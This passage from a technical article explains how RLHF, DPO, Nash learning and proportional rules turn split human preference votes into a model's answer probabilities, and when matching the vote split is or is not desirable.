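| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

With β at 1, the logistic gap reproduces the vote exactly. The hinge gap comes close for the 7 to 3 vote, but only by coincidence. A developer could raise β to 1.18 to make the hinge model write A seven times in ten, but the model would then write the majority's choice seven times in ten whatever the size of the majority.

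*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, under the logistic model, the best model weights each response by its vote share raised to the power 1/β. The paper puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In its example, a survey asks how to reduce income inequality, and 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model would choose the minimum wage in 99.996% of its answers.

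The choice of loss still matters for close votes. When the vote is 51 to 49 and β = 0.1, the logistic model writes B 40% of the time, while the hinge model almost never does. Lowering β to 0.01 removes most of that difference, because the logistic model's odds of writing A rather than B rise to 55 to 1.

DPO has the same property, since its z is β times the change in the log-odds of writing A instead of B. Fitting a 7 to 3 vote sets z to 0.85, so with β at 0.1 the log-odds have to change by 8.5. Used as a reward model, the trained model correctly predicts that 70% of people prefer A, but if it started out equally likely to write either answer, it now writes A instead of B 99.98% of the time. A DPO model's accuracy in predicting how many people prefer each answer is therefore not evidence that its own answers reflect those preferences.

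### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to describe a trained model virtually disregarding minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data alone won't prevent it.

Disagreement can be lost because β is small or because the reference model is lopsided. If the reference model never writes B, the trained model can't either, because training multiplies a starting probability of zero. Less extreme starting odds also matter. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write B as A, and people favour A by 7 to 3. With β at 1, the trained model still favours B by 429 to 1, and with β at 0.1 it favours A by 4.8 to 1, so neither setting reproduces the 7 to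 3 split.

Such starting odds seem to be normal. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is due to response length, since a response's probability is a product with one factor per token and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but they point out that the training target is still wrong.

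### Training a model to match the votes

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the model write each response with probability proportional to exp(score). For two responses, that means odds of exp(z), which are the vote odds if the scores come from a logistic fit. They add an unknown function R(π) to each response's score, where π is the probability of writing it. At the maximum, score + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching also requires the score to equal log π plus a constant. Putting these together gives

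R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant,

and the solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the best model. Averaged over responses, −log π is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. The new objective therefore rewards variety and drops the reference model altogether. Its weight has to be exactly 1.

This preference-matching regularisation can only pass on information that is in the scores. If the hinge scores differ by 1, it would make the model write A 73% of the time, whatever the size of the majority that prefers A.

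Preference matching also failed in its pure form, because it removed the reference model that had been keeping the text readable. If a sensible response outscored every meaningless string by 10, it would be 22,000 times as likely as any one of them, but a million such strings would together get 98% of the probability. For the small model OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary training and 2,344 after preference matching. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

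Their practical version rewards variety only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and applies the usual penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole response rarely has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, and it is unclear how well a guarantee about whole responses carries over to them.

The test compared the model's relative probabilities for two responses with the reward model's, using a divergence that is zero for a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models improved, but even a model that always wrote the same one of two equally scored responses would have a divergence of only 0.69, so the Llama model was still far from matching the reward model. Its average response also grew from 108 tokens to 254, its perplexity rose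 from 4.8 to 5.6, and its entropy fell, although a bonus for variety should raise entropy.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate its influence from the reward for variety. Their Soft Preference Learning has one weight, α, on entropy and another, β, on staying close to text that the reference model finds likely. The best model's odds are

(starting odds)^(β/α) × (vote odds)^(1/α).

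Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the odds from the vote stay unchanged, while starting odds of 1,000 to 1 shrink to 2 to 1. In the example where the reference model favours B, a 7 to 3 vote for A then produces odds of 1.2 to 1 for A.

Slocum and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models this way. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the temperature did, on all nine combinations of measures they tried. But quality still declined as α rose, and the best setting lay between ordinary DPO and full proportionality. These tests show that the method makes answers more varied, but not that the variety matches how people would vote.

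### Randomising is not the same as representing

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win head-to-head comparisons, can produce varied answers without rewarding variety. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that when β is close to zero and no pair is tied, the Nash model spreads its answers over several responses exactly when no response beats every other by majority. Fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on a single response whether or not one beats all the others.

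The paper argues that one response rarely wins a majority against every other. If at least three annotators rank the responses independently and at random, the probability of such a winner goes to zero as the number of responses grows, and the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The proof allows some responses to be more popular than others, provided their popularity differs by no more than a fixed factor. That condition could hold for a thousand possible poems, but the result is of little use for a question with a few very unequal answers. With only two responses, the Nash model always writes the majority's choice, even when the split is 51 to 49.

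Even when the Nash model mixes its answers, the proportions needn't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences then form a cycle, with 65% preferring A to B, 75% preferring B to C, and 60% preferring C to A.

| Response | People's first choice | RLHF, β near 0 | Nash learning | Population-proportional rule |
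|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 100% | 20% | 35% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 30% | 25% |

RLHF with logistic scores always writes B, which has the highest Borda count, while Nash learning writes B least often. The last column comes from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, which tries to recover the size of each group from pairwise votes. If 60% of people prefer C to A, at most 40% can have A as their first choice. The paper's rule finds the lowest such limit for each response and sets the response's probability in proportion to that limit.

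The limits aren't always exact. In the earlier example about disciplining pets, the balanced response beats each of its two rivals by 55% to 45%, so its limit is 0.55, even though only 10% of people rank it first. The rule gives it 38% of the answers and the others 31% each. This split is arguably good, but it isn't proportional to first choices, which can't be inferred from pairwise votes alone.

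The paper also proves that no rule can both give every group some representation and always choose a response that beats all others. Its experiments measure this trade-off. The proportionality score is calculated by dividing how often the model gives each group's favourite answer by that group's share of the population, then taking the lowest result. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality score |
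|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Film recommendations | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Writing style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| Writing style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |

The film test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured wins against a film chosen at random. The other three tests trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured wins against its original version. The colour preferences came from simulated people, and the expertise and style comparisons came from GPT-4.1. Increasing proportionality lowered the win rate substantially for films and colours, and in the colour test the worst-served group still received only 9% of its proportional share.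 On ordinary prompts, the two methods had nearly the same win rate. GPT-4.1 also sorted those answers into groups, which added noise according to the paper, so the small gains in proportionality are hard to interpret.

### When one answer is better

A developer might reasonably not want proportional answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, if everyone prefers A but 20% of labels flip at random, a model that matches the labels will give the worse answer one time in five. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to the majority can help when disagreement is random error, much as a majority vote does.

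Even when every vote is sincere, a model that matches the split in users' preferences satisfies fewer of them than one that always gives the majority's answer. If 70% of users want A, 30% want B, and the model always writes A, 70% get what they want. If it writes A seven times in ten and B the rest of the time, the figure falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The minority gains, but gets its preferred answer only three times in ten, and the majority can no longer rely on getting its own. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* therefore proposes that the model return the majority's favourite whenever there is one, and randomise only when there is no clear winner.

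The best reply is that people in the minority on one question may be in the minority on the next, and a model that always follows the majority would then never give them the answer they want. Slocum and colleagues also worry that such a model could reinforce dominant views as more people rely on it for information. Both are good reasons to keep minority views in a model's answers, but picking one view at random is a crude way to do it, because a user who asks about disciplining a pet and gets only one side's view doesn't learn that there is another.

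Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. Vote shares can't identify these prompts, because a split vote can come from mistakes or from differences in taste.

Proportional answers make most sense where people are nearly indifferent or variety is useful. Short stories benefit from variety, for example, but Slocum and colleagues' DPO model repeatedly used the name Dr. Amelia in stories about a doctor. Variety can also help with a question that has one right answer, if the user can check many attempts. Suppose annotators prefer one approach to a geometry problem by 60 to 40, but only the other one works. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, DPO uses the working approach about once in 59 attempts, while a proportional model uses it four times in ten. On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions,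 Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on the easy and medium problems.

When a user needs to know how opinions are split, the model should report the percentages. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90 to 10 split and a 20 to 80 split call for different menus. The chain would learn almost nothing about the split from a single sampled answer.

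For matters of personal taste, the model can start with one answer and adjust it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that random answers are undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. They train one model to commit to an answer and a second model to see that answer and improve on it. When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, the second model can move from each response to the one that beats it, so a dissatisfied user sees all three within three attempts. In their experiments, the second model's answers consistently beat those from RLHF and Nash learning.

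Safety is the clearest case against training a model to match the split in annotators' preferences. If 10% of annotators prefer the response that complies with a dangerous request, a model that matches them exactly will comply 10% of the time, so a user can eventually get the dangerous answer by repeating the request.
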